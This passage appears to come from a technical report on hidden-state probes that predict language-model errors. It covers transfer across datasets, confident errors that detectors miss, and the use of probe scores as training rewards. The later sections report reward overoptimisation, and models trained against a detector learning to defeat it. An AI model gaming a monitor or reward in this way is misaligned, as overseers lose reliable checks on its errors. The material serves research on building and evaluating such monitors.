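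Two details limit the use of these numbers as a reference for other studies. First, Li and colleagues set the direction of each score using the test set, so a detector that ranked answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.2 would appear as 0.8, hiding the failure that Poulis and colleagues found. Second, when Li and colleagues trained and tested ICR Probe on the same dataset, it averaged 0.611 for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Deng and colleagues reported 0.744 after moving it to other datasets. Transfer is unlikely to improve a detector that much. The implementations or the data preparation must differ, so a ranking from one paper may not hold in the other.

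### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Much of the disagreement comes from how different the new cases are from the old ones. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the same artificial task, and Tong and colleagues kept the same kind of two-way choice. RAGTruth and SQuAD differ in their prompts, their answers and probably in what makes an answer wrong, so they share much less that a probe can rely on.

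Distance is only part of the explanation, because adding a single "not" was enough to reverse a nearly perfect probe's predictions. This happened because the training statements could not separate two directions that both seemed to encode truth. A change that looks small to a reader can greatly affect a probe if it alters the one property that stayed constant in training.

More varied training data can separate such directions. In the SpikeScore experiments, training on CoQA gave the best average for all four models, including 0.858 for Llama 3.1 8B. Deng and colleagues suggest that CoQA's conversational style resembles the follow-up turns their method scores. The dataset's passages also come from seven domains, which may have helped.

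How large an improvement looks depends on the baseline. For Llama 3.1 8B, SpikeScore leads SAPLMA by 0.21, the best method without training by 0.08, and ICR Probe by 0.04. The 0.08 lead matters most to an operator who has token probabilities and repeated samples, because methods without training have no training set for new subjects and tasks to differ from.

### Remedies

**Mixed training data** is the most direct remedy for a misleading cue. In the two-feature example, adding an equal number of answers from the dataset where errors are less common with tables would bring the weight on tables to zero. The AUROC would then be 0.70 everywhere, including on the original training set, where it was 0.86 before. Some loss on the original training set is to be expected and doesn't mean the mixing failed.

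Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on one task transferred poorly, but training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Zhang and colleagues' mixed results with agents show that this gain isn't guaranteed. Adding datasets also won't help if they all share the same cue. For example, if longer answers are wrong more often in every dataset, the probe will still learn to flag long answers.

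**Normalising the scores** means shifting and rescaling them so that each dataset has the same average and spread. This needs no labels and can correct a misplaced threshold. In the dataset without tables, moving the threshold to flag half of the answers again would raise recall from 0% to 70%, with a false-alarm rate of 30%. But normalising doesn't change the order of answers within a dataset, so it can't improve the AUROC there or undo a reversal. It also assumes that errors are about as common as before. If only 5% of the new answers are wrong, flagging half of them would mostly waste reviewers' time.

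**Choosing the layer** takes little work, provided that the choice doesn't rest on the training task alone. In the experiment with city statements, layer 4 and the middle layers looked almost equally good on the training task, and only the negated statements showed the difference. Choosing a layer by its pooled score on a dataset like RAGTruth could favour the layer that best identifies the task. It seems better to pick the layer that does best on datasets left out of the fitting. Since facts and arithmetic become readable at different depths, a predictor for both may need several layers.

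**A few labels from the new domain** can fix more than normalising can, and the number needed depends on what the team wants to correct. The cheapest repair keeps the old probe and fits two numbers, a and c:

new log-odds = a · (old log-odds) + c

Changing c moves the threshold, and a negative a corrects a reversed ranking. With 20 wrong and 20 right answers labelled, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about 0.09. A sample of this size is enough to detect a strong reversal but not to distinguish an AUROC of 0.65 from one of 0.75. Azaria and Mitchell improved accuracy on generated statements by changing the threshold alone, which required only about 75 labels.

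If the AUROC is close to 0.5, adjusting two numbers can't help, and the team has to refit the probe. Refitting may take several hundred labels, judging by Lee and colleagues' tests. When labels are scarce, a reasonable compromise is to add the new answers to the old training set and give them extra weight, although the probe could then keep relying on the old cue.

### A procedure for testing transfer

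1. **Collect datasets that differ in the ways that use will differ.** Include several topics, answer formats and task types. Add reworded versions of some questions, including negated ones, and label the new answers separately, since rewording can change what the model says. Dubanowska and colleagues also recommend checking that a supposed truth signal obeys simple logical rules such as negation.

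2. **Hold out a whole dataset at a time, then a whole task type.** Holding out one trivia collection while training on another tests a new source of questions. To test a new task, leave out every summarisation dataset together. Methods that only need tuning have to go through the same test.

3. **Make every choice on the remaining datasets.** This includes the layer, the penalty on large weights, the direction of the score and the threshold. The best way is to repeat the holding-out inside the training data. With six datasets, that means five inner fits for each of the six outer tests, or 30 for each setting tried.

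4. **Report the AUROC beside two reference values.** One comes from the same kind of probe trained on the held-out dataset, and the other from token probabilities or another signal that needs no training. Suppose the transferred probe scores 0.70, a probe trained on the new task 0.82 and token probabilities 0.72. The transferred probe then adds nothing on its own, but labelling answers from the new task could be worthwhile.

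5. **Apply the frozen threshold and count.** Give the recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of answers flagged, and work out the precision at the base rate expected in use. Kotte's thresholds usually broke their error limit on a new dataset, so this step will often fail even where the AUROC looks acceptable.

6. **Measure what labels would buy.** Repeat the test after adjusting the threshold with 50 labelled answers from the new dataset, after fitting a and c with 100, and after refitting the probe with 500. Keep these answers out of the final count.

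7. **Report each dataset, and give the worst one prominence.** SpikeScore's average of 0.858 after training on CoQA hides an AUROC of only about 0.73 to 0.74 on competition mathematics, according to repeated runs with different follow-up prompts. A team whose users ask mathematical questions needs the lower figure.

8. **Keep the language model fixed throughout.** Otherwise the results mix two kinds of shift, and detectors trained on one model's raw hidden states scored only 0.47 to 0.52 on another's in *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

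If the predictor passes on some task types and fails on others, the operator can use it only for the types where it passed and check the other answers another way. The operator then needs a reliable way to recognise the task type, which is often easier than recognising an error, as it was on RAGTruth.

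## Examining the wrong answers that pass

Recall averages over every kind of error, so it can look acceptable even when the predictor passes nearly all errors of one kind. Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers. 800 of them change when the model is sampled again, and the predictor flags 80% of these. The other 200 are the same in every sample, and the predictor flags only 10% of them. Overall recall is 66%, but the repeated errors, which are only a fifth of the total, account for 180 of the 340 that reach users.

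A wrong answer is a confident error if the model gives it high probability or repeats it when sampled again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and counted an error as confident if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of confident errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Confident errors therefore become a larger share of all errors as models improve.

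The share also varies between models of similar size. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three models answer about 6,100 questions on company filings, then sampled eight more answers to every question that a model got wrong. All eight matched the original wrong answer for about 62% of the errors by Qwen3-8B, 44% by Gemma 2 9B and 13% by Llama 3.1 8B.

### Where confident errors come from

A wrong answer can pass because the model learned a false belief in training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on documents that present invented facts as true. Adding a notice that the document was synthetic and false weakened the resulting belief only when the invented fact was egregiously false.

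A model can also misread the question or the material supplied with it. In Wang's study, it might take a figure from the wrong year or the wrong line of a table. Between 27% and 38% of the confident errors left out at least one number the correct calculation needs. Changing the question doesn't always expose a misreading. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) changes a quantity in the question and checks whether the model's new answer follows from the procedure in its original reasoning. A model that misreads both versions in the same way passes this check, as 95 of 579 wrong solutions did.

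The third cause is a mistake that later steps build on. For example, the model reads the right numbers but subtracts them in the wrong order, and the rest of its reasoning is consistent with that mistake. Calculation errors were the largest group in Wang's study, at 38% to 53% of confident errors, and wrong signs added another 11% or 12%. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected errors planted in a model's context with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer.

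A model may confidently give a wrong answer to a question it answers correctly when asked in another way, so a confident factual error isn't always a false belief. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then asked them again in other natural prompts and collected the errors. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives a similar range of 10% to 40%.

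To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' hidden states towards those typical of right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, compared with 5% to 7% on questions it could not. The difference supports the distinction between errors made despite knowledge and errors made for lack of it, although most errors of both kinds remained.

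### How much worse detectors do on confident errors

Tan and colleagues compared detectors on two test sets with the same numbers of right answers and errors. The errors were all inconsistent in one set and all confident in the other. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
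| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Token probabilities | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Science probe plus a second model's probe | 0.941 | 0.866 |

Semantic entropy does slightly worse than guessing because a confident error has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary between samples. The probes do better, but Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, an advantage that an ordinary predictor lacks. The probe that scored 0.792 was trained on confident errors and no other kind of error, and a probe trained on a mixture could do worse.

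The last row adds a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B as it reads Llama's answer. A second model helps when it doesn't share the first one's mistake. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a confident error.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are less optimistic. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

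share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept the same 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.28, the average for probes in this study, this rises to about 8.5%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed the share of false claims that both accepted, so the second model's accuracy matters more than its family. The results also differ because Gorbett and colleagues used true-or-false claims, on which two models can easily make the same mistake, while open questions have many possible wrong answers.

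A team that can review a fifth of all answers would catch 20% of each kind of error if it chose the answers at random.

| Model | P(True), all errors | P(True), confident errors | Probe, all errors | Probe, confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 23% | 45% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 22% | 44% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 7% | 38% | 26% |

For Llama, the probe catches 26% of the confident errors, while P(True) catches only 7%, fewer than random selection would. When we count all errors, the probe looks hardly better than P(True). The result on confident errors is consistent with Carmichael's finding that a probe catches some errors that output confidence misses.

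Among the answers on which all samples agreed, the probe's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single output score. Its advantage over a combination of output scores was largest for slips. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.73 on calculation errors and 0.76 on wrong signs, compared with 0.56 and 0.55 for the combination. The gap was smaller on misread figures, where the probe had 0.76 and the combination 0.68.

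These AUROCs should be compared with a higher baseline than 0.5. In a pilot test, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.625 over all answers, because even random hidden states carry surface features of the text. Llama's 0.70 is therefore a modest result. For two of the three models, a second set of financial questions produced too few confident errors to establish an advantage.

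### Sorting wrong reasoning traces by repeated continuation

A wrong final answer doesn't show whether the problem was too hard for the model or whether one bad step ruined an attempt that could have succeeded. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues separate these cases in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They cut each wrong trace at about every second step and had the model continue from each cut, usually eight times and sometimes sixteen. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the model's chance of success from that point.

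For each cut, the method takes the largest share found at that cut or any later one. The trace counts as recoverable at that cut if this share is above 10%. Here are three invented wrong traces, with eight continuations from each cut.

| Trace | Before reasoning | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Beyond the model |
| B | 50% | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% | Spoiled at step 6 |
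| C | 50% | 38% | 63% | 25% | 25% | Near miss |

Trace B has no successful continuation from step 2, but three of eight succeed from step 4, so step 2 did not make a correct answer unreachable. After step 6, no continuation succeeds. Trace C still had a fair chance of success at its last step but ended with a wrong answer. "Beyond the model" means only that the sampled continuations almost never succeeded, and a larger sample might contain more successes.

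The researchers applied this analysis to two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using 144,000 traces from each on hard mathematics problems. About 53% of the 8B model's wrong traces were on problems beyond its ability, 38% were spoiled at one step, and 9% were near misses.

They then trained a probe to predict whether each trace's final answer was right. The probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from two layers, step by step. For the 8B model, its AUROC was 0.81, versus 0.77 for a classifier using eleven features of the visible text. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had required in advance before crediting the hidden states. The next table gives the share of wrong traces that the probe missed at a threshold of 50% risk.

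| Type of wrong trace | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 72% | 80% |
| Spoiled at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The threshold explains part of these high rates. Only about 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a calibrated probe rarely gives a risk above 50%. A lower threshold would miss fewer errors of every type, but the difference between types would remain, because a randomly chosen near miss had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen spoiled trace 76% of the time. After the researchers controlled for difficulty, trace length, answer position and the initial chance of success, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a spoiled trace for the 8B model. For the 4B model the gap was 3.7 points, below the minimum they had set for a meaningful effect.

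The probe may partly measure how settled the answer is. At the last step, a near miss could still end right or wrong, whereas almost every continuation of a spoiled trace ends in a wrong answer. The study didn't test this explanation.

#### The order depends on the training

A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the order, giving near misses a higher risk than spoiled traces only 40% of the time at 8B. For wrong traces, it was trained to predict the share of successful continuations at each step instead of the final outcome. This almost guarantees the lower risk for near misses, since a near miss by definition still has successful continuations at its last cut and a spoiled trace has none or almost none. The two probes also differed in their attention pattern, step weights and training schedule, so the change in target may not explain the whole reversal. The hidden states alone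 don't determine which failures look riskier, and an operator can't assume that a new probe will miss the same types as an old one.

#### Finding the step that spoiled the trace

For a trace whose steps are numbered from 0 to L − 1, a simple rule guesses the failing step from length alone:

failing step = f · (L − 1), rounded

The factor f comes from other traces. With f = 0.75 and 13 steps, the guess is step 9. For the 4B model, the rule's guess was within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of spoiled traces. A probe trained to find the failing step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested reached 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

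The hidden states may still contain information about the failing step. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training scheme, but not clearly under another. The labels are noisy because each rests on a few continuations, and a processing fault often made the probes read a token from an earlier step than intended. The obvious alternative is to search for the failing step with fresh continuations. A simulated search came within two steps of it in 80.4% of cases, but this figure is too favourable because the simulation reused the stored continuations that had defined the failing steps.

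The failing step usually came about three quarters of the way through the 8B model's traces, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning usually first goes wrong in the first 30% of a solution. The two studies measure different events. A model can make a mistake early and still be able to correct it for many steps, until it commits to the result.

### Confidence that follows consistency

A predictor that measures how settled an answer is will pass errors on which the model is settled. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested when this happens. They trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. As in Kadavath and colleagues' work, training changed both the language model and an added linear layer.

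Accuracy on a question was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy over the M options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A predictor that has learned accuracy will report almost no confidence here, and one that has learned consistency will report a lot.

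On subjects held out of training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from only 0.04 before training to an average of 0.73 after. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some kinds of arithmetic and predicted its accuracy on a closely related kind, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical subjects absent from its training, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many medical questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

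Training on one dataset and testing on the others showed the same pattern. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across all the test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. Consistency is still useful on a new subject because a competent model's consistent answers are mostly right, but it can't be used to detect the confident errors.

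### Can a predictor detect what the model wrongly believes?

Yax and colleagues suggest why these errors may be undetectable from a model's internal states. A predictor that reads those states has access only to what the model learned. If the training text contained a falsehood, the model may encode it as strongly as a truth, and recalling either could produce the same internal signal, which would leave the predictor unable to tell them apart.

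*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for this. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly say that he studied there and wrongly say that he was born there. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed an error as associated if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did, and as unassociated otherwise. An example of an unassociated error is a guessed birthplace for someone the model has learned nothing about.

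For Llama 3 8B, existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which users are more likely to ask about. A test set full of obscure names would therefore make a detector look better than it is in use.

Associated errors resemble right answers partly by definition, because they are the errors in which the model uses the name as it does for right answers. But interventions on other parts of the network also showed that associated errors and right answers depend on the same components. This is good evidence that detectors often respond more to whether the model is recalling something than to whether what it recalls is true.

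#### What labels can add

Despite this argument, a predictor can sometimes flag a false belief. Hidden states also encode what the question is about, so a probe trained on labelled answers can learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

Suppose a model often names a country's largest city when asked for its capital. In the probe's training data, the model was wrong on 60 of 100 questions about countries whose capital is a smaller city, and on 5 of 100 questions about other countries. If the model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, a probe that detects the first kind of question can assign that answer a 60% risk of being wrong, even if nothing in the model encodes that the capital is Canberra.

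Several results fit this account. Yax and colleagues' models did learn their true accuracy on questions close to the training data, including questions they consistently got wrong. In Wang's study, a probe that used only the question and its documents, before the answer began, had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that a predictor trained on many models' records did no worse on other models than on the one it was built from. This predictor also outperformed models trained to predict only their own correctness, which suggests that much of what a predictor learns from labels is a pattern of errors that an outside observer could learn too.

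The errors in Wang's study are mostly misreadings and slips, because the documents supply the facts, so the study provides little evidence about false beliefs. Tan and colleagues come closer to testing these. Their probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on confident errors in science and trivia when trained and tested on the same dataset.

#### Where the reply stops working

Labels help only if errors follow a pattern that the predictor can recognise. In the example, the 40 right answers about countries with smaller capitals get the same 60% risk as the 60 wrong ones, so the probe can flag only all 100 or none. A false belief about a single obscure fact doesn't belong to any such group, so the wrong answer will pass unless that question was in the training data.

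The reply also fails on unfamiliar kinds of question, as the earlier transfer tests suggest. Moving Wang's probes between the two financial datasets lowered their AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and they usually did worse than output scores on the new dataset. Gorbett and colleagues built a detector for false claims that two models both accept. Its score fell from 0.82 to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unseen datasets.

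Finally, the labels have to come from a source that doesn't make the same mistake. If a judge model also gives Sydney as Australia's capital, it will mark the answer correct, and the predictor will learn to rate it as reliable. For these questions, reference answers or a search of reliable documents are safer than a judge model's unaided answer.

A probe can therefore flag some false beliefs in the areas its labels cover. In other areas, the argument from false belief is largely right, and the operator needs evidence from outside the model.

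### Reporting recall by error type

1. **Freeze the predictor and its threshold, then collect every wrong answer in the final test set.** Include the flagged ones. Looking only at missed errors shows which types are common among them, but recall also needs the number caught.

2. **Separate confident errors from the rest.** Draw at least eight more answers to each question with the live sampling settings, and call an error confident if all of them agree with the original. Wang also reports a looser limit of six out of eight, which is a useful check. To measure precision as well, resample some of the right answers and weight them to represent the rest.

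3. **Assign a cause without looking at the risk scores.** For questions from memory, ask directly in several wordings. Repeating the same wrong answer suggests a false belief, while mostly right answers suggest that the original prompt caused the error. For questions about documents, check whether the reasoning contains the right inputs. If it does, the error is probably a slip, and if it doesn't, a misreading. Keep an "unclear" group instead of forcing every case into a type.

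4. **Sort long reasoning traces by continuation where the cost allows.** A random sample of wrong traces is enough to estimate recall for each type. The sorting also suggests a remedy, since another attempt may fix a near miss or a spoiled trace but probably won't solve a problem beyond the model.

5. **Give the counts and intervals.** With 30 errors of one type and a recall of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±18 percentage points. If the predictor catches none of 20 errors, its true recall for that type could still be as high as 14%.

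6. **Compare each recall with the share of all answers flagged.** A type with recall at or below that share gets no benefit from the predictor. Report the text-only baseline in the same way, which Subhnil and colleagues did not do, so it isn't known whether the text classifier misses the same types as their probe.

7. **Weight the types by harm and choose a separate check for the ones that pass.** A calculator or a program can catch slips in arithmetic, and a search can test factual claims. For misread documents, a second model can extract the relevant figures without seeing the first answer. Lowering the threshold is worth trying too, but if one type's scores overlap almost completely with those of right answers, it will mostly add false alarms.

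## Using the score to train the model or choose its answers

A predictor's recall can change once its score affects which answers the model gives. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the predictor flags 30 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Its recall is 75%. If training then teaches the model to give only the kinds of answer the predictor doesn't flag, in the same proportions as before, 10 of every 70 answers will still be wrong. The predictor will flag none of them, so its recall will fall to zero.

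The error rate has fallen from 40% to 14%, but recall is now zero because every remaining error is of a kind that the predictor misses. An operator who estimated the error rate from the number of flags would conclude that the model had stopped making mistakes. This can happen even if the model does not work against the predictor, because any process that keeps the answers the predictor passes also keeps the errors it misses.

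### Choosing among several answers

Selection also happens without training if the system draws a new answer whenever the predictor flags one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when a system draws N answers and picks one at random from those that pass:

chance of a right answer = (a / s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the chance that an answer is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. In the example, a is 0.60 and s is 0.70. The chance of choosing a right answer is 60% with one answer, 78% with two and 83% with three, but it never exceeds a/s, which is about 86%.

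This calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose the model gets 90% of one half of the questions right and 30% of the other half, and the predictor catches 75% of the errors in each half. The totals are the same as before, and withholding the flagged answers still leaves 14% wrong. But redrawing until an answer passes leaves 20% wrong, because the system answers more of the hard questions instead of withholding them. Answers that take more attempts to pass are also wrong more often, with error rates of 14% on the first attempt, 29% on the second and 36% on the third.

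*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a similar result for imperfect checkers and reports that false passes did become more common as models needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programs checked by unit tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where false passes were more likely. If a false pass is harmful enough, the best number of attempts is zero. A system that redraws answers should therefore limit the number of attempts or treat a late pass as riskier than an early one.

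A system can also pick the answer with the lowest risk score. The result then depends on how accurate the predictor is at the very bottom of its range, which AUROC doesn't measure. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines several judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the best-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judge models. On the science questions in GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

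False alarms can also hurt performance. When an agent had only one attempt at each software issue, filtering its patches with a checker lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct patches that the agent couldn't replace.

### Rewarding agreement

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Hathidara's agents, described earlier, earned a reward for stating their confidence accurately. Here, answers earn a reward when the predictor rates them as reliable, so its score is used as a proxy for correctness.

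*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising a learned score eventually lowers the true quality it is supposed to measure, both with reinforcement learning and when picking the highest-scoring of many answers. In the 100-answer example, the error rate levels off at 14%, but here quality improves and then declines. A search for the best score favours answers that the scorer overrates, and a longer search finds more extreme cases.

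He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show this with rewards that need no labels. In their main example, an answer earns 1 if it matches the majority of the model's own answers to the question, and 0 otherwise. If each round of training reached its optimum, the probability p of the majority answer would become

new p = k·p / (k·p + 1 − p)

where k is above 1, and is larger when training allows the model to move further from its previous version. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, and k is 2. Three rounds raise the wrong answer to 62%, 77% and then 87%, while the right answer falls to 10%. Training has turned an error that repeated sampling could have exposed into a confident error.

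The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems this way. At first it kept up with a model trained on the correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five label-free rewards and varied the batch size, the sampling temperature, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, and rewarding low entropy made them repetitive.

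*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained by majority vote on science questions correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 as the maximum speed of a wheel. All its samples agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

He and colleagues found that training on agreement was safe and useful on small datasets. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

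### Goodfire's "Features as Rewards"

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer unsupported claims in long factual answers, and to correct or retract the ones it did make. The reward came from probes on hidden states.

To get labels, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the checkable claims in about 77,000 answers and search the web for evidence. It marked 23% of roughly 5 million claims as unsupported. They then trained two probes on these labels. One finds the tokens that make up each claim, and the other estimates the risk that the claim is unsupported.

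When that risk is at least 0.7, the system shows the claim to the model in a separate prompt. The model chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short passage doing so. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades of such passages, estimate whether a correction or retraction succeeded. That estimate becomes the reward if the passage passes checks for readability and specificity. The maximum reward is 0.95 for a correction but only 0.65 for a retraction, because retracting is easier.

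During training, the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the text, so the model being trained can raise its reward only by writing different text. If the probes read the hidden states of the model being trained, training could also raise the reward by changing those states without making the text more accurate.

The probes also made training affordable. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check every passage by web search would have cost an estimated $344,000.

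#### The 58% reduction

The paper's main result is a 58% reduction in unsupported claims. The table shows averages per answer over three training runs, calculated from the paper's detailed results. In the last row, the system inserts the best of 32 candidate passages after each flagged claim, and the model continues writing from there.

| | Unsupported claims | Caught by the probes | Missed | Recall |
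|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 62% |
| Trained model | 15.8 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 61% |
| Trained model with inserted passages | 9.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 56% |

The reduction has three parts:

- **10 points** come from the trained model making fewer unsupported claims without any help.
- **35 points** come from the inserted passages, which lead the model to make fewer unsupported claims in the rest of the answer.
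- **13 points** come from the passages resolving flagged claims. They resolve about 3.1 claims per answer, but the model also wrongly corrects or retracts about 0.9 true ones.

Training accounts for less of the headline 58% than it seems to. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, reports that inserting passages written by the original model already gives a 24.9% reduction in later claims. That leaves about 10 of the 35 points for training.

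The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. With inserted passages, the number fell to 59.1, a drop too small to explain the result. Scores on standard benchmarks changed little.

#### How well the probes held up

The probe that estimates each claim's risk is the one mentioned in the section on thresholds. Its AUROC was 0.94 in validation, but when used with inserted passages, its recall was only 0.56 and its precision was 0.85. The system therefore did nothing about 44% of the unsupported claims, and it flagged only about 2% of the others. A strict threshold can explain most of the low recall. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the equally spread normal curves from the thresholds section give a recall of about 56% for an AUROC of 0.94.

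If training had removed only the kinds of error that the probes catch, as in the 100-answer example, the number of missed errors would have stayed at 6.6. It fell to 6.2, and to 4.2 with inserted passages. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the reward didn't depend directly on this probe's score. The probe only selected the claims the model had to revisit.

Training put more direct pressure on the two probes that grade passages. Among passages about claims that were in fact unsupported, Gemini judged 17% successful before training and 52% after, so the reward and the outside grade rose together. The researchers then used these probes to choose the best of 32 passages written by the trained model. About 55% of the chosen passages succeeded, whether the probes read the frozen copy's hidden states or the trained model's own. The probes therefore still seem to rank passages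 well enough to be useful after training.

The quality of the score matters. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used a language model's written ratings as the reward, and the trained model made more unsupported claims than before training. They attribute this to the rating model being poor at telling good passages from bad ones, but they didn't repeat the experiment with the final method.

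Training also made the model accept nearly every flag. Keeping a flagged claim earned no reward, even if the claim was true. The original model left about 37% of wrongly flagged claims unchanged, whereas the trained model left almost none. False alarms therefore do more damage after training. In about 3% of answers with inserted passages, a wrong correction near the start made the rest of the text go wrong.

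The biggest weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation. Any mistake the probes learned from Gemini would count as a success in the evaluation. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but don't report how often they agreed with Gemini.

They also say that stronger optimisation might change the result, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point". In some other experiments, models trained against a detector learned to defeat it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* says that the field has a limited understanding of how to use monitors in training. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, supports the research but does not expect the methods to be used in frontier models soon, because they would be very awkward to fit into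 current training systems.

### Safeguards

**A frozen reader** takes fairly little compute, and Prasad and colleagues' results are consistent with it working. But they didn't train a comparison model with the probes reading that model's own hidden states, so we can't tell how much the frozen copy contributed. A frozen reader also doesn't address selection, because training still rewards false statements that the reader rates as reliable.

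**A second predictor that isn't used to train the model** can reveal errors that the first one no longer catches. If it also has a recall of 75% and its misses are independent of the first one's, it will catch seven or eight of the 10 errors left in the 100-answer example. In practice, predictors often miss the same errors. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. Taking the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one call raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on GPQA it cut that share by a quarter.

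Prasad and colleagues' claim-risk probe is the closest example of a predictor kept out of the reward, but the same grader produced its labels and the reward probes' labels. A better second predictor would use labels from another source. The team should not use it to choose answers or training runs, because it would then become an optimization target too.

Adding a second signal to the reward can also help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. With this method, the accuracy of the majority vote stayed stable during training, while with ordinary majority voting it fell sharply.

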